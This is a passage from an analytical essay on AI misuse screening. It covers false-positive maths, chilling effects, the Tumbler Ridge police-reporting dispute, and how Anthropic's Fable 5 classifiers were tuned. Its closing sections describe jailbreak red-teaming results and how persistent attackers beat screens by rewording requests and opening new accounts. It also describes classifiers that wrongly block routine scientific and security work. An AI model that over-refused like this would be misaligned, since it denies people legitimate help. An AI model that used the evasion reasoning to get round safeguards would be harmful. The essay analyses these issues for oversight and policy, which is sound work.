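*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but defends the underlying rule. It argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are competitive. This is a fair point, since few companies would let competitors use a product to build its replacement. It is a less persuasive reason to enforce the rule through the same system as the weapons screens. Users then have to work out which blocks protect the public and which protect Anthropic, and they have a reason to doubt both kinds.

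The rule is still in force in a narrow form. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wanted a programme to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. He had been much more relaxed about the visible filters. In his Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described the cybersecurity and biology filters as sensitive and possibly frustrating, but said Anthropic was within its power to impose them and was being consistent.

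Public pressure worked quickly, but it worked because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, on page 13 of a 319-page document. If the company had said nothing, outsiders would have had to notice slightly worse answers to about three requests in every 10,000.

### Questions that people stop asking

Critics also worry that people will hold back requests because they expect a refusal, a mark against their account or a stranger reading their words. This is known as a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because unsent requests, unlike blocked ones, leave no record.

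One of the best-known attempts, *Chilling Effects* (2016) by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined how Wikipedia readership changed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency became news. Penney chose 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, using keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. He compared the articles' monthly views before and after the disclosures. Views fell at once, and a rising trend turned into a decline. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same changes.

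The design has limits. Page views don't show who stayed away or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. There was also only one set of disclosures, so Penney could make only one before-and-after comparison.

AI screening could have a smaller or larger effect than the one Penney found. It could be smaller because Wikipedia's readers had reason to fear a government, which can arrest people, whereas a screener usually just sends a question to a weaker model. It could be larger because people often explain their whole situation to an assistant, under an account tied to their name, while opening an encyclopedia article reveals only an interest in the subject.

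The evidence from Fable itself is anecdotal. The Understanding AI article reports that its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system switched to a weaker model. Fable answered the same question normally soon afterwards, but first impressions can last. Someone who builds language models of genomes replied to Lambert's post that they wouldn't "even try to talk to Fable".

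Reactions like this also distort the figures that operators use to judge their screeners. Suppose toxicologists send 1,000 harmless questions a day and the screener flags 100 of them, a false-positive rate of 10%. If they stop asking half of the questions that trigger it, they send 950 and the screener flags 50. The rate drops to about 5%, so an operator that watched only the rate would conclude that things had improved, even though the screener is no better and toxicologists are learning less.

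Defenders of screening can answer that it is meant to deter some people, such as a would-be poisoner who gives up for fear of detection. They can also argue that, with fallback, a toxicologist who gets an answer from Opus has less reason to stay away than one who gets nothing. Both replies have some force, but deterrence works best on people with a lot to lose from a misunderstanding, so it affects a toxicologist with a licence and a reputation more than someone already planning a murder.

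### Who has to prove what

Some biologists reject the premise that their questions need screening. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline under a US export-control order, an anonymous biologist made this argument in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the Cremieux newsletter. All technology is dual-use, the biologist writes, so anyone who wants special restrictions on one technology must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad, and imagining a catastrophe is not enough. The United States once listed cryptography as a munition and strictly controlled it, but few people now remember that policy. According to the biologist, people more easily remember restrictions that lasted, such as aircraft certification, and so think regulation has a better record than it does.

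The biologist's other main argument is that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, which reasoning alone can't replace. A perfect drug for a disease may exist among the 10<sup>60</sup> or so possible drug-like molecules, but no amount of intelligence is enough to find it without experiments. Someone designing a weapon would face the same obstacle. If abilities therefore grow gradually, society can wait for signs of danger and respond to them, without imposing broad restrictions in advance.

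The essay also harshly criticizes the evidence for Anthropic's restrictions, which comes partly from tests whose questions, settings and answers outsiders cannot inspect. The biologist did inspect BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test of data analysis in biology that has nothing to do with weapons, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were evidently from a mouse. The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. The newsletter's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI developers, and the essay relies on two of Mechanize's essays for its account of technological progress.

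Anthropic first responds that the scale of the harm matters, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons whose effects stay local. It adds that some practical barriers have weakened, because synthetic DNA costs less and standard kits and laboratory machines are easy to get. If materials are less of an obstacle, the know-how that an assistant provides matters more.

Anthropic has only a little evidence of uplift. In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven chemists with doctorates worked with Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model provided significant uplift over the internet-only group. In another exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. But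 every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it.

The same testers found weaknesses in Mythos 5 that support the biologist's argument. It made arithmetic mistakes that people had to catch, and without special prompting it struggled to propose anything beyond the published literature on threats. It also presented invented numbers as confidently as ones it had looked up. The biologist's argument depends on how the assistant compares with other dual-use tools, such as cheaper DNA synthesis, and none of the trials makes that comparison.

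The choice of who bears the burden of proof settles the policy, because neither side can prove its case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad biology screen causes 100 deaths a year by delaying medical research, and that the catastrophe it guards against would kill 10 million people. The screen is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than 100 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in 100,000. No trial with ten chemists can detect a change that small or rule it out.

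The biologist's case for openness is stronger than the case for waiting. Anthropic could let more independent scientists examine its tests under confidentiality agreements, and a company that restricts a whole profession's work owes that profession more than a summary. Waiting for proof is reasonable when the first sign of trouble is likely to be small, but with an engineered virus, the first unmistakable sign could be an outbreak, and current kinds of tests would probably not give a warning beforehand.

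Still, precaution doesn't justify making a screen arbitrarily broad. Fable 5's classifiers were so broad at launch partly because Anthropic wanted to release the model sooner. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold it back for weeks or months while refining the classifiers. Most users probably gained from Anthropic's choice, but the biologists, who didn't make that choice, bore most of the burden.

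### What can follow a flag

A ban or a visit from the police is more serious than a blocked question. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it along with the surrounding messages and the account's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

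The staff have to interpret what they read. OpenAI notes that people talk to ChatGPT about violence because they are writing fiction, studying history or frightened by the news. A novelist's chat history could contain pages of planning for a fictional murder.

Companies can also ban people without concluding that they meant harm. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic did this, as a precaution, to the scientists in its September 2026 report. A critic of overreach would find this alarming. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had the opposite worry, that the public was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction "voluntarily". He wants Congress to ban catastrophic uses by law. Both complaints concern a private company making the decision and answering to nobody else for it.

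### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered both banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned it but did not report it, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a report. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence and that some employees had urged the company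 to alert Canadian police.

OpenAI set a high bar for reporting users to the police. According to Seek Your Sounds, the company said that reporting too readily can cause distress, for example when officers turn up at a user's home. But banning the attacker achieved little on its own, because she had used a second account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company discovered this account after the police named her.

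The case differs from the venom question because the danger lay in what the user might do, and nobody has suggested that ChatGPT supplied secret knowledge. But it shows that a screener's operator can end up being the only one who has seen a warning sign about a named person.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its reporting criteria. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can report it, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

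That admission is the critics' best evidence. Under the same law, the same messages would now be reported to the police because a company had revised an internal document. Giansante contrasts this with banks, which must by law flag transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat.

A legal duty to report would put the threshold under public control but has its own dangers. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". A company that faced penalties only for failing to report would probably report too much. People who want help with violent thoughts might then stop confiding them to an assistant, and OpenAI would lose the chance to direct them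 to support.

Knowing about the shooting also makes the original decision look easier than it was. A fair judgment of the old threshold would require knowing how many other accounts looked like the attacker's and what their owners went on to do. Canada's AI minister took a step towards finding this out when he asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

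From January to June 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page. The page doesn't show how many cases OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative.

### What changed in Canada

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to DW. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The call would have come eight months before the attack. Officers might have intervened, or they might have found too little to act on.

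On June 10, the federal government introduced a bill that would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new duties on online services, including AI chatbots, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys. CKOM reported that the bill would also require crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an advocate CKOM interviewed, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

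Even public authorities have had difficulty finding out what happened. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* that the office of the province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, asked in February for OpenAI's policies and its records of the attacker's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order.

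A company can have good legal reasons to contest an order, including its users' privacy. But OpenAI's staff could read the attacker's messages in June 2025, while a regulator was still trying to obtain the records more than a year later.

### Notice, appeal and audit

Published rules are the least demanding check, and both companies already have some, but readers can predict little from them. Anthropic says that Fable's classifiers cover "a large fraction" of dual-use biology, including toxicology and drug design. A pharmacologist can infer from this that the classifiers will probably interfere with their work, but not whether a particular question will get through. More detailed rules would help the pharmacologist but would also show attackers where the boundary lies. One compromise is to list the allowed categories in detail and describe the prohibited ones only generally, since attackers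 would learn much less from a list of safe subjects.

Notifying users has little downside by comparison, and the June reversal made it standard for all of Fable's fallbacks. Developers who use the API get a reason and its category, so they can tell whether a biology rule or an AI-development rule stopped them. The notice doesn't identify which passage triggered the fallback, which matters when the passage is in a file or search result that the user never read. A promise of notice also can't prove that there are no hidden safeguards, so someone outside the company has to be able to check.

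The options for appeal depend on how serious the decision is. OpenAI lets people appeal a ban and says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", although an appeal is supposed to be able to change the outcome. For a blocked request, Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" button and says that reports of wrong blocks help it narrow the safeguards. These reports may improve the classifier for everyone, but they don't get the pharmacologist an answer.

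A blocked question doesn't need a formal hearing, because most people would rather rephrase and move on, but bans and police reports need more review. In a fair appeal against a ban, the company would at least tell the user which conduct led to the ban, accept evidence such as a publisher's contract for a crime novel, and give the case to someone who had no part in the first decision. A police report is harder to appeal, since warning a dangerous person could defeat its purpose. It would be more practical to have independent reviewers check a sample of past reports and of cases that the company decided not to report.

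The remaining check is audit, the only one that could uncover a secret rule. Canada has taken a first step, as meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported in April that the country's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report. However, protocols are instructions to staff and don't record what staff did, which is largely what the dispute over Tumbler Ridge is about.

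Two American schemes will bring in outside auditors. The first stems from the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, after the companies have chosen their auditors. The second is an Illinois law signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

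Neither scheme is specifically about screening. Auditors of internal controls usually check whether a company has a procedure and follows it. They might confirm that Anthropic tests each new classifier before release without checking whether the classifier blocks too many toxicologists or whether a rule against helping rivals belongs among the safety rules. A company could pass every year while its screen grew broader, as long as it documented each expansion.

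To answer the critics, an audit would have to examine the screener's decisions. Auditors would randomly sample exchanges that the screener flagged and exchanges that it allowed, and have independent toxicologists or security researchers judge them. They would compare the categories the system actually uses with the published ones, and send identical requests to the public model and an unrestricted copy to check whether the public model's answers were being secretly weakened. They would also review bans and police reports, including cases where staff disagreed. Much of this requires reading what users wrote, so the audit that would best restrain the operator would also expose private conversations to more people.

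## How often the screen is wrong

Almost all the requests a screener flags are probably harmless, even if the screener is very accurate. People who want help with serious harm are so rare that a tiny error rate on everyone else's requests produces far more flags than their requests do.

### Why most flags are false

A screener's precision is the share of its flagged requests that are in fact harmful. It depends on the base rate *p* (the share of all requests that are harmful), the share *r* of harmful requests that the screener catches, and the false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless requests that it flags):

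precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction counts the harmful requests that the screener flags, and the bottom counts everything it flags.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that an assistant handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The screener catches 95 of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's final cascade refused. It therefore flags about 50,000 harmless exchanges, and its precision is 95 ÷ 50,095, or about 0.2%. A reviewer would have to read more than 500 flagged exchanges, on average, to find a harmful one.

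Even if the screener caught all 100 misusers, its precision would still be about 0.2%. Halving the false positive rate would almost double that precision.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that looks for break-ins in a computer system's logs. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software never misses an intrusion, it must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

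Axelsson worried mainly about the person who has to respond to the alarms. Drawing on research into operators of power stations and paper mills, he thought most people would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. A human reviewer at an AI company who has dismissed 500 harmless flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too. Automated blocking avoids this problem, but users might get tired of being wrongly blocked, and they can move to another assistant.

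By contrast, more than 99.99999% of the exchanges the screener allows in the example are harmless, because it allows almost 100 million harmless exchanges and misses 5 harmful ones. An operator who advertised that figure would reveal very little about the screener, because 99.9999% of exchanges would be harmless with no screener.

### What a second check adds

Operators can improve precision by checking flagged exchanges again. If a second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 85 true flags and 500 false ones remain, which raises precision to about 15%. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful exchanges, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

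The result depends heavily on the base rate, which a provider can't work out from its flags alone because it doesn't know how many harmful requests the screen missed. With the same error rates, precision would vary as follows.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Precision after one check | Precision after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 63% |
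| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 99% |

This calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A developer might measure the second check's 1% error rate on ordinary traffic, where most exchanges are easy to judge. But the harmless exchanges that reach the second check are those the first wrongly flagged, such as a toxicologist's questions about separating venom. If the second check also wrongly flags 20% of those, 10,000 false flags remain and precision stays below 1%. Two checks that work differently, like Anthropic's probe and its external classifier, are less likely to share mistakes. A human reviewer who sees only the same text may share many of them, because the text doesn't show who is asking.

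Another option is to wait for more flags before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between responding to every break-in alarm, which is costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring alarms, which makes the system useless.

If false flags fall on users at random, an AI provider can avoid acting against nearly all harmless users by waiting for a user's third flag. A developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, has a 39% chance of getting at least one but only about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more.

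But false flags are concentrated among people whose daily work looks suspicious. Such a person might have a 1% chance of a false flag on each request, and would then expect ten flags in 1,000 requests. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 blog article by Vaughan, explains that repeated flags in OpenAI's coding tool Codex could lead OpenAI to send all of a user's requests to a weaker model, including those unrelated to security. Users' complaints suggested that ordinary work on sign-in systems, network protocols and browser cookies could set off the classifier. A rule that acts only after several flags would catch these developers almost as reliably as it would catch attackers.

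### When a false alarm is worth it

A flag that is 99.8% likely to be wrong can still be worth acting on, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Let *q* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the screener has seen. Let *C*<sub>fp</sub> be the cost of blocking a harmless exchange and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>fp</sub>, and allowing has an expected cost of *q* × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Blocking is the cheaper choice when the second is larger, which happens when

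*q* > *C*<sub>fp</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>fp</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a user $10 in lost time, and a harmful exchange that gets through does $100,000 of damage on average, since most misusers fail. The system should then block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A flagged request in the example has, on average, a one in 527 chance, so the screen is worth having. It costs honest users $500,000 and prevents $9.5 million of damage.

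However, the threshold should depend on the least suspicious of the flagged exchanges, not the average one. If those have only a one in 50,000 chance of being harmful, the system should let them through, even though the screen as a whole does more good than harm.

When a harmful exchange could be catastrophic, the threshold for blocking becomes very low. If each harmful exchange did $100 million of damage on average, the system should block anything with more than a one in 10 million chance of being harmful. An exchange picked at random already has a one in a million chance, so under this rule the provider would refuse everybody. Anthropic gave a milder version of this argument for Fable 5's near-total block on biology. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic".

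The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on *C*<sub>miss</sub>, which should include only the harm that the answer adds. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If answering a harmful request raises the chance of a pandemic by 1 in 100,000, the expected damage is $100 million, and the rule requires refusing everyone. If it raises the chance by 1 in 100 million, the expected damage is $100,000, and a fairly narrow screen is enough. Uplift trials are too small to distinguish these cases, so choosing between them requires judgement.

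False positives also vary a lot in how much harm they do. A student whose question about proteins goes to a weaker model loses almost nothing. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO, a security publication, that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. This is one expert's experience, but a wrongful block that gave an intruder more time inside a hospital's network would contribute to the kind of harm the screen is meant to prevent.

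Fallback changes both sides of the calculation. The honest user loses only the difference between a strong answer and a weaker one, which can be called *d*. The misuser still gets some help, which does damage *W*. Falling back is therefore better than allowing when

*q* > *d* ÷ (*d* + *C*<sub>miss</sub> − *W*)

If *d* is $1, *W* is $20,000, and a miss still costs $100,000, the threshold for sending an exchange to the weaker model is about one in 80,000, compared with one in 10,000 for refusing it. The system should therefore send an exchange with a one in 50,000 chance of being harmful to the weaker model rather than refuse it. A wide safety margin with fallback makes economic sense for this reason, unless *W* is as large as *C*<sub>miss</sub>.

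More serious responses need better evidence. If a wrongful ban costs a user $5,000 and a justified one prevents $100,000 of damage, the threshold for a ban is a precision of about 5%. Flags from the first check are far below that, at 0.2%, but those that survive both checks exceed it, at 15%. Yet if each flag came from a different account, about 500 of the 585 people banned would have done nothing wrong. The rule still favors banning them because it counts total costs, regardless of who bears them. A wrongly banned researcher could reasonably object to that, so a fair operator would want much stronger evidence than the rule requires.

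### Fable 5's record

Anthropic has reported several changes in how often Fable's screener intervenes. The September figure in the table comes from ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

| 2026 | What changed | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launched with broad classifiers | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July | A new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
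| August | Narrower biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, with revised cybersecurity rules | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives |

The June figure came from early data. When a Business Insider reporter asked Fable how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the main types of cancer are, the system switched to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

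A session can contain many requests, so the share of sessions with a fallback is usually much higher than the share of requests that trigger one. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests triggered one. With 100 requests per session, it would be about 0.05%. The 5% figure also includes blocks that Anthropic intended, and probably some that stopped real misuse, so it isn't a false positive rate.

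After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier in July to block it. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often, but didn't say how much more often. The company lists debugging as a benign use, so flagging debugging requests was a mistake by its own rules.

The August figure counts fallbacks, which can drop even if the classifier misses more dangerous questions. Suppose Fable's old biology classifier produced 100 fallbacks, 90 on harmless questions and 10 on dangerous ones. A new classifier that produces 15 might catch all 10 dangerous questions and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones, or it might catch only 5 dangerous questions and wrongly flag 10 harmless ones. Both would count as an 85% reduction, but in the second case the classifier would miss half of the dangerous questions.

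Anthropic checked that the revised classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't say how often it failed to. A real improvement is plausible, because the revision targeted everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, which are the easiest to allow without helping an attacker. While Anthropic was tuning the classifier, users reported that harmless requests triggered it and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

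The September figure depends on Anthropic's definition of a false positive, which the safety report on Fable 5.1 gives as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a classifier that blocks a pharmacologist's question about venom is working correctly, because toxicology is on the blocked list, though the pharmacologist would call it a mistake. Similarly, Anthropic has said that it blocks a "large fraction" of low-risk dual-use cybersecurity requests on purpose. A company could reduce its official false positives without allowing any more requests, by declaring that it had meant to block them.

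Anthropic loosened its rules by letting Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often lack. Part of the improvement users noticed in September therefore came from this change, and would have happened even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

To test the new classifier on defensive work, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is a better measure than a count of fallbacks because it tries to identify which requests were harmless. Its main weakness is that the model sorting the sessions may make the same mistakes as the classifier, and would then leave out the sessions that the classifier gets wrong.

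The same report shows the trade-off between the two errors. Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but it failed to catch every request in a test set of prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology as strong. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ by less than one percentage point on scientific research tasks, but this gap is only an indirect sign of how much the safeguards interfere. It measures lost performance, so it can't be compared with the figures for fallbacks and false positives.

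### What is known about misses

Misses are harder to count than false positives because a wrongly blocked toxicologist can complain, while someone who gets an answer and plans to misuse it has good reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning that they catch all or nearly all of them. This is useful evidence that the screen covers the intended categories. It doesn't measure the miss rate in real use, because attackers change their requests until something works.

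A screener that catches every harmful request in a test can still miss similar requests later. One that misses 1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test of independent examples. A 1% miss rate would be excellent against casual misuse, but a persistent attacker could send hundreds of requests until one gets through.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs after the assistant has answered. Anthropic adds a short instruction to the end of a conversation, and Claude assesses whether the conversation was harmful, giving the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

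Self-assessment missed 22% of the conversations that another classifier flagged as harmful. This isn't the share of misuse that Fable's safeguards miss, because self-assessment doesn't block anything and the other classifier can be wrong. If that classifier catches only 90% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment finds none of the rest, the true detection rate could be about 70%. It could also be higher than 78%, because some of the conversations that self-assessment didn't flag may have been harmless.

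The false positive rate is also why the check needs a priority score. A 1% rate on 100 million harmless conversations would produce a million false flags, far too many for people to read.

The most direct sign of misses comes from Zhang and colleagues, who say that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. They don't say that this was the kind of misuse Fable's blocking classifiers are meant to stop, so it may reflect gaps in coverage more than errors by the screener. Either way, a company relying only on its other methods would have underestimated how much misuse there was.

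More encouragingly, only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was available for only about two of those months. The report also includes only the most notable cases Anthropic found. The low count could reflect a very good screen, but it could also reflect attackers who preferred cheaper models or hadn't yet been caught.

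### What outsiders have measured

The clearest outside measurement of both errors in one system is SecureBio's BioTIER test of OpenAI's assistants, described earlier. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the rate of correct refusals rose by about 17 percentage points and the rate of wrongful refusals rose by 3.7 points.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is harmful. Astra would then catch about 17 more harmful requests in every 100,000 requests, but wrongly refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones. The share of refused requests that are harmful would fall from about 6% to under 2%. The change is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 220 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Most people would accept that trade for questions about growing a dangerous virus, but few would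 accept it for minor mischief. The real rates could be quite different, because the test's harmless requests are not a random sample of what biologists ask.

The other outside biology tests described earlier are narrower. The biomedical challenge problems revealed wrongful refusals in particular fields, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* showed that a system can be both too strict and too lenient on the same subject. These results go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic's August revision targeted educational and clinical questions, so a test of the launch version is weak evidence about the current one.

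Much of the evidence about security work consists of complaints. Vaughan points to dozens of reports about Codex on the code-hosting site GitHub, including one from a user who said they had been reorganising the interface of their own program, with no security content. Such reports prove that false positives happen and help developers find out why, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people whose requests go through don't file reports. A few days after launch, the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that nobody independent had measured how often Fable 5 flagged ordinary development work.

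Someone could measure the false positive rate fairly easily by collecting a random sample of real tasks from volunteer developers, having security experts mark the harmless ones, and running them all through the assistant. The sample would have to be large if errors were rare. At a rate of 0.05%, a tester would need 20,000 harmless requests to expect ten false flags.

### Who gets the false alarms

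An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 4% of Fable's sessions come from biologists, chemists and security workers, and 90% of those sessions trigger a fallback, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be about 4.1%, below the 5% that Anthropic reported at launch. Those professionals would find the model nearly useless for their work, even though most users would hardly notice the screen.

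Error rates could similarly differ by language. Developers translate some of the invented conversations they use to train classifiers, but a translation may not resemble how people write in that language. A screener that relies on the assistant's own computations might also do worse in languages where the assistant does worse, and Anthropic says the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Suppose 95% of requests are in English, with a false positive rate of 0.04%, and the rest are in a language where the rate is 0.24%. The average would be 0.05%, but speakers of the second language would get false flags six times as often as English speakers.

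To check whether false alarms are more common in some languages, a tester could send the same harmless questions in several languages and compare how often the screener flags them. Borderline questions would work best because the screener flags them more often, so a difference would show up in a smaller sample. Fluent speakers should write the questions in their own words, since machine-translated questions would test the screener only on the kind of text it may already have seen in training.

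A screener with the same error rates for every group can still treat groups unequally. Suppose one request in 100,000 from one country is harmful, and one in a million from another. In the earlier example, a flag would be right 1.9% of the time in the first country and 0.2% of the time in the second. If the operator treats all flags alike, flagged users in the second country get the same treatment despite being more likely to be innocent. The operator could equalise precision, the share of flags that are right, by flagging requests from the first country more readily, but honest people there would then get more false flags than honest people elsewhere. As long as the base rates differ and the screener makes mistakes, the operator can't equalise precision and both error rates at once.

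Adjusting thresholds to an account's trustworthiness has the same problem. It can reduce total errors, but it shifts false positives on to people the provider knows little about, such as someone with a new account or a retired pharmacologist with no employer to vouch for them. An operator that reports a falling average error rate should therefore also report the false positive rate for new and unverified accounts, which may have risen.

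## Whether screening stops determined people

A screen that misses one harmful request in 100 will stop almost everyone who asks once and gives up, but a determined person can keep rewording the request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance.

Bans make repeated attempts harder. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of getting an answer, so they need 14 accounts for an even chance. Someone acting on impulse probably won't open 14 accounts, but a patient criminal might buy them.

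Skilled people also need less help from the assistant. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) measures how much AI helped real attackers with speed, scale and depth. An experienced hacker already knows how to break into a network, so a screen mainly keeps them from attacking more targets, faster and with fewer people. The value of a screen against such people is roughly the time and money they spend getting past it. Anthropic set a fairly modest target for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, expecting them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

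### What testers achieved against Fable 5

Before the launch, Anthropic gave testers a set of offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had stopped the model rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic reported the results in June 2026.

| Tester | Effort | System attacked | Result |
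|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | About five days on each of two approaches | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One exploit for the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks |
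| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |

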